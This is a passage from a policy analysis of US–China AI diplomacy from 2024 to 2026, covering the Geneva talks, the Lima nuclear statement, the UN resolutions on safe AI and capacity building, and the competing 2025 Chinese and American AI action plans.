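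After August, the public record contains no date for further talks, no refusal to hold them and no official explanation. The Democrats lost the White House in November, and Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. The governments did not agree to revive them until May 2026, and when they met that September they kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

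The reasons no second round followed are a matter of conjecture. Beijing may have delayed in the hope of concessions, or because it preferred to wait for the next president. The phrase "at an appropriate time" fits either motive. American officials may have seen little point in another day of protests about chips. That would fit their silence about a second round, though governments often say nothing about meetings they have not scheduled. Lack of time may be enough of an explanation, since Sullivan's visit came only ten weeks before the election and both sides were also preparing for a meeting between their presidents.

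### Geneva and the five questions

In Geneva, China asked for relief from American restrictions. Neither readout records a request on capacity building. China complained about the restrictions in print and, if the four participants remember correctly, probably also demanded relief during the talks. It did not make relief a condition of talking, since it attended while the controls were in force and then agreed to attend again.

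The United States made no concessions on chips, and the two delegations adopted no safety measures. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) acknowledged that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but wrote that the two sides had identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He did not name these areas.

The two governments agreed to talk after the chip controls were imposed, and after the talks and the protest that followed, they agreed to talk again. This counts against the view that unmet demands closed the channel. Linkage seems to have done more modest damage by using up part of the only seven hours the two governments spent on the subject, a loss that would have been minor over ten meetings.

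### The nuclear statement in Lima

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' readouts include the phrase. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

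The American and Chinese readouts share the sentence on nuclear weapons but differ in their other points on AI. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. China's first readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, leaves out both points and adds cooperation to promote AI "for good and for all".

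A day later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs restored the missing points in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which mentions AI risks, making AI safer and caution in the military domain. The omission was therefore probably a matter of emphasis. Both governments also recorded that they had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI that year.

Xi complained about technology again, saying that nobody should deprive the Chinese people of their right to development and that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave. The Biden administration used that phrase for its policy of strictly guarding a small set of advanced technologies. Analysts at Australia's Lowy Institute thought these remarks kept to Beijing's standard talking points. Biden did not give way, and Sullivan said afterwards that the administration would keep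 the policy until the end of its term and advise its successor to do the same.

How much China conceded by agreeing to the nuclear sentence is debatable. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). He noted that the United States had made such a pledge in 2022 and that China's military had not.

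MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement and neither country's restraint depended on the other's. In their view, each government wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, so the negotiators decided only when and where to say so.

Sullivan, however, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly with a close partner. At the press briefing in Lima, a reporter recalled that China had refused to join a similar pledge in Seoul two months earlier and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speculate, but said that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

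China did shift its position on a principle that would have been hard to oppose in public. The presidents set up no way to check compliance and did not say what counts as human control, such as whether a person must assess the evidence of an attack or only approve a machine's recommendation.

### Lima and the five questions

In Lima, China complained about technology restrictions and asked for them to end, though more softly than Xi had at Woodside a year earlier. As at Woodside, it attached no condition to the request. It mentioned capacity building only as part of a general wish for AI that benefits everyone.

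The United States made no concessions on chips, and Biden told Xi so in the same meeting. It still obtained the most concrete US–China commitment on AI risk up to that time.

American restrictions came both before and after the Lima agreement, which makes the sequence clearer than in any earlier episode. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the agreement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. It also added two dozen types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and 140 organisations to the Entity List. China's Commerce Ministry retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment, but Beijing did not withdraw the nuclear statement.

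## The 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity building

On 1 July 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a five-page resolution, drafted by China and co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries with AI. The two governments had held talks in Geneva seven weeks earlier and published different accounts of them. China's account did not mention capacity building.

Resolution 78/311 followed resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States led the earlier resolution, which was adopted in March, and China co-sponsored it.

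### The American resolution of March 2024

The American resolution began as a statement about safe AI, and American diplomats broadened it to win votes. Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield began seeking China's support in December 2023, and her team accepted comments and changes from 120 countries, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Developing countries got wording added about the threat to jobs and about the electricity and broadband needed for fair access to AI.

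China is not among the 55 sponsors listed in the draft of 11 March. It joined them "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). A US official said the drafters had accepted most of the edits suggested by Russia, China and Cuba.

The US-sponsored General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists bridging digital divides as its first commitment and promoting safe systems as its second. A later paragraph lists seven kinds of help for developing countries, including funding, technology transfer and the ability to use data and computing power. The United States had therefore linked capacity building to safety before China brought its own resolution to the Assembly, and for a similar reason, since most UN members care more about access to AI than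 about frontier risk.

### What resolution 78/311 covers

China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), covers only civilian AI. Its preamble limits it to "the non-military domain" and excludes military development or use. The March resolution has the same limit. Washington justifies its chip controls by pointing to the Chinese military, so the limit keeps the main American argument for the controls outside the resolution. This made the text easier for the United States to accept, but it also weakens any Chinese claim that the Assembly has judged the controls.

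The Assembly did not define capacity building in a formal sense. The nearest thing to a definition is a list in the fifth paragraph of what richer countries could provide:

- exchanges on policy, and the sharing of knowledge
- technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms"
- technical assistance, training and lifelong learning
- joint research, including voluntary joint laboratories
- AI capacity-building centres, courses, seminars and workshops

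The phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which also appears in the American resolution, means that a company or government that owns a technology can refuse to share it.

The member states do not mention chips or computing power in the capacity-building resolution. They refer to "infrastructure, knowledge and skills", whereas the March resolution includes the term "compute resources". The omission is surprising because China, which drafted the text, was itself short of advanced chips. China may have wanted to keep export controls out of the negotiation, or to avoid raising hopes of hardware it could not easily supply. No official has explained the omission.

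### Who should do what

The resolution binds nobody. The Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon", and sets no sums of money and no targets. Its requests fall on several groups:

- Developed countries, and "those developing countries in a position to do so", should increase their help. China belongs to the second group by its own description of itself.
- Developing countries should write AI into their national plans and make use of UN resources.
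- Governments, companies and other organisations should raise financing and technical assistance.
- UN agencies should provide tailored help within their existing mandates and resources.
- The Secretary-General should report to the Assembly's 80th session, which opened in September 2025, on the particular challenges that developing countries face.

Only the request to the Secretary-General specifies a product, a report, and when it should be delivered. The Assembly asked for this work to be done "within existing resources", so it provided no new money for the report.

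### Safety as a principle without measures

The member states reaffirm the American resolution of March by name and repeat its formula that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". They also say that AI should be reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights. In the first operative paragraph they give "minimizing its risks" as one aim of cooperation, and they ask governments to weigh risks as well as benefits when expanding the use of open-source AI.

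China's July resolution includes no measures for making AI systems safe. In March the Assembly had encouraged states to evaluate and test systems before release, to let users and outsiders report vulnerabilities and incidents, and to invest in safeguards, including physical security. The July resolution omits these measures, along with China's own proposals from the 2023 Initiative, such as testing by risk level and keeping AI under human control.

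The July resolution also describes the dangers of AI more mildly. In March the member states said that the improper or malicious design and use of AI "pose risks" and listed several, including discrimination, damage to reliable information, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". In July they said that these "could pose potential risks and challenges", without listing any. Neither resolution repeats the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, although the United States and China had both endorsed it in November 2023.

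The July resolution asked states to do nothing new about safety, so it was not a safety agreement obtained in exchange for capacity building. This omission can reasonably be defended, since the resolution was about assistance and kept the earlier safety wording in place by reaffirming the March text. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study of China's language at the UN in 2024 and 2025, offers a less generous interpretation. It finds "deliberate use of normative ambiguity", meaning principles broad enough for many political systems, which limit outside scrutiny and leave Beijing free to vary its policy at home. Both accounts fit the July text.

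### The clause on the business environment

The resolution's sixth paragraph contains the wording that could bear on American restrictions. In it, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The preamble lists "sale" and "procurement" among the stages of that life cycle. A Chinese diplomat can argue that a government discriminates when it lets its companies sell to or invest in some countries and not others.

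The phrase appears almost word for word in the American resolution of March, which also defines the life cycle in the same way. There it was part of a long paragraph that began with the duties of private companies, and the Assembly recognised a need for more collaboration between governments, business and researchers to create the environment it describes. China's July resolution gave the phrase its own paragraph and addressed it to the whole international community. This small drafting change makes the sentence much easier to quote against a government.

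The United States could still read the clause as harmless because it is only a recommendation, applies to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems in civilian use, and does not mention chips. Objecting would also have been awkward, since the United States had accepted the phrase in its own resolution.

The preamble contains a vaguer hint. In it, the member states note with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI innovation and cooperation. This wording is probably left over from China's usual objection to "unilateral coercive measures", which Beijing regards as illegal. But the resolution names no such measures, so a country that considers its export controls lawful can agree with the passage.

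| | Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | 143, including the United States |
| Scope | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |
| Main subject | Safe AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries |
| Safety measures | Testing before release, incident reporting, safeguards | None beyond general principles |
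| Computing power | Among the needs of developing countries | No mention |
| Business environment | A need for more collaboration to create a fair and open one | A call on the international community to provide one |
| Follow-up | No report requested | Report by the Secretary-General |

### How China won consensus

China's mission to the UN made its plan public in May 2024. Its spokeswoman said the resolution would complement other countries' initiatives and that China wanted consensus as soon as possible, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports that China then held four rounds of consultations with member states, as well as bilateral exchanges. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said his team had "actively taken on board" reasonable suggestions.

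Xinhua does not say what those suggestions were or which sentences changed. Comparing the resolution with the 2023 Initiative gives some idea of what China was willing to give up. The Initiative's "equal rights" for all countries to develop and use AI became "equal opportunities" in the resolution, with an added reference to intellectual property. Instead of calling for AI to be shared on open-source terms, the resolution acknowledges that open-source software has both benefits and risks. It also omits the Initiative's objections to "exclusive groups" and "technological monopolies". China may have dropped some of this language before sharing a first draft, so the comparison cannot show which changes American negotiators obtained.

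The American mission presented the result as its own success. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the negotiations had made the Chinese resolution "further the vision and approach the U.S. set out in March". The overlap between the two texts supports his claim. Refusing to join would also have set the United States apart from more than 140 countries on a resolution about poverty and training that required nothing of it. Bloomberg called the resolution "largely symbolic" and saw it as part of a contest between the two governments to write the rules for AI.

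The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. In the United Nations press summary, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, the Chinese representative's speech covers poverty, connectivity and human rights, and includes no criticism of the United States.

### Fu Cong speaks to reporters

The criticism came shortly afterwards, when Fu met the press. He first called the two resolutions complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity building. He thanked Washington for its "positive role" and hoped for closer cooperation (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Associated Press).

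He then criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," he said. He argued that the rule would not help AI develop healthily and would divide the world over AI standards and governance rules, and he called on the United States to lift it. The South China Morning Post quoted him as saying that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody.

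"Sanctions" was a loose term for a rule that was still a draft and that governed what Americans could do with their own money. But Fu also made a more precise criticism, that the American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. He was holding the United States to the language of a clause that the Assembly had just adopted, in a text that both governments had sponsored.

Whether China voiced the consensus or the complaint therefore depended mostly on who was speaking and where. In the Assembly hall, China spoke for a resolution that had to be acceptable to the United States, and it kept to general wording that each country could interpret for itself. To reporters, Fu spoke only for China and could say what he thought the wording meant. He could keep the complaint without losing American support, since American diplomats did not have to answer him in the resolution.

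Fu's remarks show a drawback of this arrangement. If a government expects its partner to cite an agreed phrase against it the same afternoon, it has a reason to resist that phrase next time, even if the phrase is harmless. Vague language helped the two governments agree in July 2024, but it also left them with different ideas of what they had agreed to.

Fu also raised military AI, which both resolutions exclude. He said that the world should reduce the dangers of military AI, and that China broadly supported a proposal by some countries for a separate Assembly resolution on the subject. He attached no conditions about investment or chips to that support.

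### The action plan of September 2024

In late September 2024, after the resolution, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced China's own *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) at a UN meeting attended by Serbia's president and ministers from Indonesia and Zambia. The plan sets out five goals and ten actions for China to take, including joint laboratories, AI for farming, public education and language data.

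Only one of the plan's ten actions has a numerical target: the Chinese government promised to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. For most of the others, China says it is "ready to" cooperate. The plan doesn't specify a budget, a number of scholarships or an amount of computing power. One action, deepening cooperation on the AI industry and its supply chain, would also serve Chinese commercial interests by giving Chinese companies partners and customers abroad.

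Safety is the last of the plan's five goals and the last of its ten actions. Under the goal, China supports common frameworks for assessing AI risk under the UN, and joint risk assessment of AI research and applications. Under the action, it offers to share policies and technical practices in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation. These subjects are useful and more concrete than anything in resolution 78/311. If the plan's provisions on data protection and algorithmic bias are also counted as safety, the total is two of the five goals and two of the ten actions.

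Wang's speech was sharper than the plan. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang 2024), he said that countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate" and that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. As in July, China raised its objection in a speech and left it out of the document it wanted other governments to support.

Wang also gave the clearest explanation of why Beijing links these subjects. He said that AI governance covers ethics, safety, standards, capacity building and institutions, and that a "biased or selective approach" to it is "neither advisable nor feasible". But he did not say that China would refuse talks about safety alone, and a month earlier he had agreed with Jake Sullivan to hold a second round of AI talks.

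### The Group of Friends

Wang also proposed a "group of friends", the UN term for an informal circle of countries that promote a cause together. China and Zambia launched it in New York on 3 December 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. The group works as a caucus within the UN, unlike the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026.

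Representatives of more than 80 countries came to the first meeting. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. The turnout indicates interest more than commitment, because attending is not the same as joining.

The timing of the launch is more significant than the attendance. China's UN mission opened its capacity-building group a day after Washington's December chip controls, and on the same day that Beijing retaliated with its ban on mineral exports. American diplomats attended while the trade dispute was escalating as sharply as it had at any time that year.

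Zambia was a good choice of partner because it had sponsored the American draft in March, which made it hard to dismiss as a member of a Chinese bloc. China Daily (2025) reported that Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, later praised China's readiness to share expertise and urged other countries of the Global South to join. The partnership gave China an African co-chair for an initiative it had designed, and gave Zambia a prominent role in a field where it has little industry.

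### How much training took place

The Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held the first workshop in Shanghai within two months of the resolution, and nearly 40 countries took part, according to Wang. China Daily described a May 2025 gathering at Tsinghua University in Beijing as the second workshop.

That month, Fu (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that two seminars in Beijing and Shanghai had together drawn over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. He added that China and Zambia had sent questionnaires to the other UN member states asking what they wanted from the Group of Friends.

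A year later, *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*, published by China's intellectual property office (CNIPA), counted four open meetings and three workshops in China over two years, with nearly 200 representatives of member states. That attendance is barely higher than Fu's figure for two seminars. The third workshop may have been small, or Fu's figure may have included people who did not represent governments.

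Other programmes ran outside the Group. CGAIG (2026), a centre at Fudan University, describes a course in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026 for 21 participants from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Gambia. China's science ministry hosted the course, and the organisation that runs the country's internet domain names taught or arranged it. Belt and Road News Network reports that in 2026 China also offered dedicated training to countries in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Arab world.

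It is unclear from these counts whether China held the ten workshops it had promised to hold by the end of 2025. The Group held only three, but the promise covered seminars of any kind for developing countries, and Chinese ministries run many. The best-documented part of the programme reached a few hundred people at most, mainly officials and specialists. Such training might help a small ministry write its first AI strategy, but it would not change a country's access to computing power. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to CGTN's *China vows to make AI a driver for shared prosperity*.

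The Chinese accounts give the number of participants and countries but not the hours spent on each subject, so it is hard to tell how much of the training concerned safety. Fu described the early seminars as a place to share best practices and discuss global AI governance, which suggests more policy discussion than technical instruction in testing models. The best available guide to Beijing's intentions is the action plan, in which one action in ten concerns testing and risk. That does not support the idea that China was using capacity building mainly to spread safety practices.

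At the Group's meeting in May 2026, Fu still framed the issue as one of access. He said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", in remarks published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He listed the 2024 plan alongside the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, which includes an article on capacity building.

### The UN looks for money

The UN's main work on financing AI capacity building came from the Global Digital Compact, not from China's resolution. World leaders adopted the compact in September 2024 and used it to ask the Secretary-General to find voluntary ways to finance capacity building. The Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) appeared in July, a year after China's resolution. Both the resolution and the report grew out of the same demand from developing countries.

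The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable internet connections, unstable electricity, little computing power and few usable datasets. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Private investors rarely help the poorest countries, because the returns are too low for the risk.

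The Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a group of countries up from the lowest tier within two to four years. Governments and charities would contribute voluntarily. Large technology platforms could also donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, and creditors could cancel debt in return for spending on AI.

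The sum was already modest compared with the $10 billion in start-up money proposed in an earlier presentation on the UN's role in AI, which the development news outlet Devex reviewed. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a public tracker of the Compact, lists the financing task as completed because the Secretary-General submitted the report. The next step listed in the United Nations' *Objective 5.7* was a series of meetings with partners between September and December 2025 to discuss the report.

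The Secretary-General's description of the lowest tier counts against China's claim that its dispute with Washington and the needs of poor countries are the same problem. Some Chinese scholars still see a connection. CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* names export controls on advanced chips, data localisation rules and limits on access to computing infrastructure as causes of new digital divides.

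If the controls leave China short of advanced chips, it has fewer to spare for data centres in Africa or Southeast Asia. This could be one reason it has offered more seminars than hardware. But easing the controls would not by itself bring computing power to a country without reliable electricity.

### What each government gave up

China asked wealthier countries for capacity building in the resolution, and it asked the United States for sanctions relief in remarks to reporters. Fu demanded that Washington lift the investment rule, but he did not threaten to withdraw the resolution, refuse American sponsorship or leave the AI talks. China had ten days after the Treasury announced the draft rule to make cooperation at the UN conditional on the rule's withdrawal, but it went ahead with the resolution.

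The United States co-sponsored the July resolution and accepted the business-environment clause in a more prominent form. It made no concession on investment, and the Treasury's investment rules took effect in January 2025. The July resolution did not change the two governments' positions on safety from those set by the March resolution.

China co-sponsored the American resolution in March, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one in July. This may have been a tacit exchange, an easy form of linkage in which neither government had to give up a policy. However, none of the accounts of the negotiations reports such a bargain, and each text was mild enough for the other government to support on its merits.

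The American resolution is better evidence that capacity building can help a safety agreement. Its drafters wanted broad endorsement of testing, incident reporting and safeguards, and they got it after adding provisions on jobs, electricity and broadband for developing countries. They might have reached consensus without those additions, but Washington gave up little by making them, and in return 193 countries accepted the most detailed safety wording the Assembly had yet adopted on AI.

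That consensus also depended on an American government that wanted to work through the UN. Devex reported in 2024 that even the Biden administration was unenthusiastic about a larger UN role in governing AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* finds that the second Trump administration moved away from its predecessors' support for international institutions on AI, while China's position stayed much the same. From 2025 Beijing could still offer capacity building to developing countries at the UN, but it had less reason to expect the United States as a co-sponsor.

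## The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

China published its next main text on AI governance on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual industry fair that the government combines with a diplomatic meeting. Had China taken the text to the General Assembly, it would have had to negotiate the wording with other governments. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) has 13 points and no list of signatories. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a China Daily commentary by a Fudan University researcher, credits the plan to China and "global partners" but does not name the partners.

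Omissions from the plan are easier to interpret than omissions from a UN resolution, where China may have dropped a complaint about American policy to win American support. There was no American delegation to satisfy in Shanghai, so if the plan lacks such a complaint, Beijing probably chose to leave it out.

### "Reduce and remove technology barriers"

Point 2 of the Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" (降低和消除技术壁垒, literally to lower and eliminate them). This is the closest the plan comes to the dispute over chips. The phrase appears in a long passage on innovation, between calls to turn research results into products and to make joint breakthroughs in AI. The passage also covers bold experimentation, international research platforms and better coordination of regulation. It names no country or export control.

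Technology barriers include export bans, patents, incompatible standards and a lack of know-how, but the surrounding passage suits the last three better. A Chinese diplomat could still quote the phrase against American chip rules, much as Fu Cong quoted the business-environment clause in 2024.

The wording is also mild in Chinese. The official English introduces the phrase with "we need to", but the Chinese sentence is a chain of verbs with no word for "need". Sinocism, a newsletter that translated the plan, uses "we aim to". The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative was harsher than the English. In the 2025 plan the English is slightly firmer, though probably only because the official translators used "we need to" throughout.

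The 2025 plan does not repeat the Initiative's objections to exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures. It mentions chips once, in point 7, which gives low-power chips as an example of green computing.

No official has explained the softer language. Beijing may have wanted support from governments that buy technology from both China and the United States. It was also negotiating over trade with Washington, which was preparing that month to resume licensing sales of one Nvidia chip to China.

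### The open flow of "non-sensitive" technology

Point 5 of the Action Plan, on open-source AI, calls for cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation, safety guidelines for open-source projects, and compatibility between products from different makers. It ends by calling for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources".

The word "non-sensitive" in point 5 is a concession that some technology is sensitive and need not flow freely, which is also the principle behind American export controls. The plan does not define the word or specify who decides what it covers. If each government decides for itself, the United States can classify advanced chips as sensitive and comply with point 5 without changing its rules.

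A Chinese negotiator could reply that most AI chips serve civilian purposes and that Washington defines sensitive technology too broadly. That dispute over which technologies to control is easier to negotiate than a claim that all technology controls are illegitimate.

China has its own reasons to want the exception. It had banned mineral exports the previous December, and it may later restrict its AI models too. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published by Stanford University after the July 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes media reports that Beijing might limit access to Chinese open-source models. She thinks it is unclear whether Beijing would do so because the models are dangerous or because it fears losing know-how to foreigners. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China adds that releasing open models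 becomes riskier as they become more powerful.

### Risk assessment and emergency response

Only Point 10 of the Action Plan's 13 points is entirely about safety. In it, the Action Plan asks governments to assess risks promptly and prepare responses to specific ones. It also repeats the 2023 Initiative's requests for testing and for managing AI systems by level of risk.

The plan also calls on governments to share information about safety risks and threats, and to develop an emergency response to them. Its remaining requests are for more research funding, secure development standards, AI systems whose workings people can understand, and "traceability", so that investigators can follow a harmful output back to the service that produced it.

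The plan's request to share information about threats matters most for later events because it describes in general terms the alert system that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026. The plan does not specify who would send the information, what would count as an emergency, or whether companies would have to report to governments.

The plan's safety provisions describe the danger in less detail than the Bletchley Declaration. They do not mention frontier models, biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control, although "controllability" is among the plan's aims. A government could carry out everything in point 10 by regulating chatbots and recommendation algorithms, without testing its most powerful models for dangerous abilities.

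### Safety testing as a form of aid

Point 12 of the plan, on capacity building, encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries through shared infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, datasets and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment".

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of tests done in another. Regulators do this with some medicines and electrical goods so that manufacturers need not repeat the same tests in every market. A ministry without its own AI testing laboratory could similarly rely on an assessment made in Shanghai or London.

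The drafters presented this idea as help for poorer countries by putting it in point 12 instead of with the other testing proposals in point 10. Liu reads it the same way, as one step in a sequence that runs from joint research through the recognition of standards to the training of specialists.

The plan connects safety and capacity building more closely than any earlier Chinese text. The connection has a good practical basis, since a government cannot check AI systems without people and equipment. It also serves a commercial interest, because Chinese companies can sell their AI more easily in a country that accepts Chinese test results. That country's own regulators may then be slower to learn how to find faults that the Chinese testers missed.

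Mutual recognition between China and the United States would be much harder because each side would have to trust the other's laboratories on matters that both treat as national security.

### Does the plan make safety depend on access?

The plan's text does not make China's cooperation on safety conditional on other countries sharing their technology, though some readers may see it as such a bargain. None of the 13 points uses conditional wording to tie safety work to chips, investment or open markets. The request for information sharing in point 10 would apply whether or not American controls were in place.

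The plan comes closest to setting a condition in its preamble, which states that "only through global solidarity" can humanity realise AI's potential while keeping it safe. The Chinese phrase for solidarity, 同球共济, adapts an idiom about people crossing a river in the same boat, replacing "boat" with "globe". The preamble expresses a general belief about how the world works, and China does not threaten to withhold anything if solidarity is missing.

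The plan assumes that a country without computing power, data or trained officials can do little about AI safety, whatever it has agreed to. A donor can help such a country build capacity, but the assumption gives China no reason to refuse to discuss incidents with a country that already has all three. On this point the 2025 text is more moderate than Gao Lin's 2023 remark about developing together before governing together.

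### What Li Qiang said the same day

Chinese Premier Li Qiang opened the conference with blunter language than the plan's. He said that "if we engage in technological monopolies, controls and blockage," AI would become the preserve of a few countries and companies (Taipei Times, 2025). He called the "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" a bottleneck. The Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu reports that he also mentioned restrictions on talent exchange, meaning obstacles to researchers working across borders.

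Li did not name the United States, but most listeners probably made the connection to its limits on exports of high-end chips. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, a report for the German broadcaster DW (Sobhan, 2025), set his remarks beside those limits. Li described a shortage and warned of its effects, but the reports do not record him calling on Washington to lift its controls, as China's Commerce Ministry regularly does.

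He also tied access to benefits rather than safety, saying that "only by adhering to openness, sharing and fairness" in access could more countries gain from AI. The warning about monopolies follows the same reasoning, that restricting technology means fewer people benefit from it.

*Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), an English-language report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, covers the offer to help the Global South, joint research and open-source technology, but omits the complaint about chips. It also reports Li's statement that AI must remain a tool under human control, which is firmer than anything in point 10. A short news report has to omit something, but this omission emphasised China's offers over its grievances.

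Li said that China would share its experience and products with developing countries. He also proposed a new organisation for global AI cooperation, which China launched a year later.

### The American plan of 23 July

Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI action plan. President Trump had ordered it at the start of his second term, so it was not a reply to Beijing, and three days was too short for China to draft its 13 points in response. Li's speech could more easily have been changed in that time. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who attended the conference, told reporters that the speech "posed a clear contrast" with Trump's "America First" view of AI.

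The two plans differ on nearly every subject they share.

| | American plan, 23 July 2025 | Chinese plan, 26 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To win a race for global dominance | To make AI an international public good |
| Who should receive technology | Allies and partners | All countries, especially in the Global South |
| Restrictions | Stricter enforcement of chip controls and fewer loopholes | Fewer barriers and an open flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
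| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them | The United Nations as the main channel |
| Testing | Government evaluation of national security risks | A shared testing system and mutual recognition of results |
| Open-source AI | Support, to spread models built on American values | Support, to lower the cost of access |

The third part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* sets out the foreign policy aims, with separate headings for exporting American AI, countering China in governance bodies and closing gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment.

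The American plan makes access to technology depend on political alignment, a clearer condition than any in the Chinese plan. According to Axios (2025), the administration wants to export its "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI* adds that the plan would press allies to adopt American restrictions under threat of penalty, and that it seeks to make other countries dependent on American products. By the strict definition, Washington rather than Beijing was practising linkage that week, though it tied access to alliances and not to safety.

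Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) saw this as a change of direction. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Janet Egan contrasts it with the Biden administration's reliance on export restrictions and expects active promotion of American AI abroad. Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between claiming "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, since some foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

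The American plan also has some safety content, with more detail on research than point 10. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, includes a government programme to study why AI models produce particular outputs and how to control them, and states that researchers still poorly understand how advanced systems work internally. But the administration intended this work for American agencies and universities. The plan's main proposal for testing Chinese models was to have a government centre check them for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Officials with that assignment would not easily accept Chinese test results as equal to their own.

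### What China has done since

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan's first year. Yao, who presented the findings at the July 2026 conference, is secretary general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, where all twelve other contributors also work. The review is useful as a list of projects, but it comes from a Chinese state university and adopts the government's description of Chinese AI as an "international public good". Nobody outside China checked the results.

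The most important steps on governance took place at the United Nations. In point 11 of the plan, China backed a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. The General Assembly has since created the panel, with 40 experts, and the first dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. China cannot claim to have caused either, because world leaders had already agreed to both in 2024.

Ministers from China and Southeast Asia agreed to work towards a China–ASEAN AI Safety Network. It would assess the safety of algorithms, give early warning of risks from models, detect faked images and recordings, and coordinate emergency response. The network is the closest match to points 10 and 12 in the review, but it was still a proposal in July 2026. China also promised African governments closer exchanges on AI risks and misuse.

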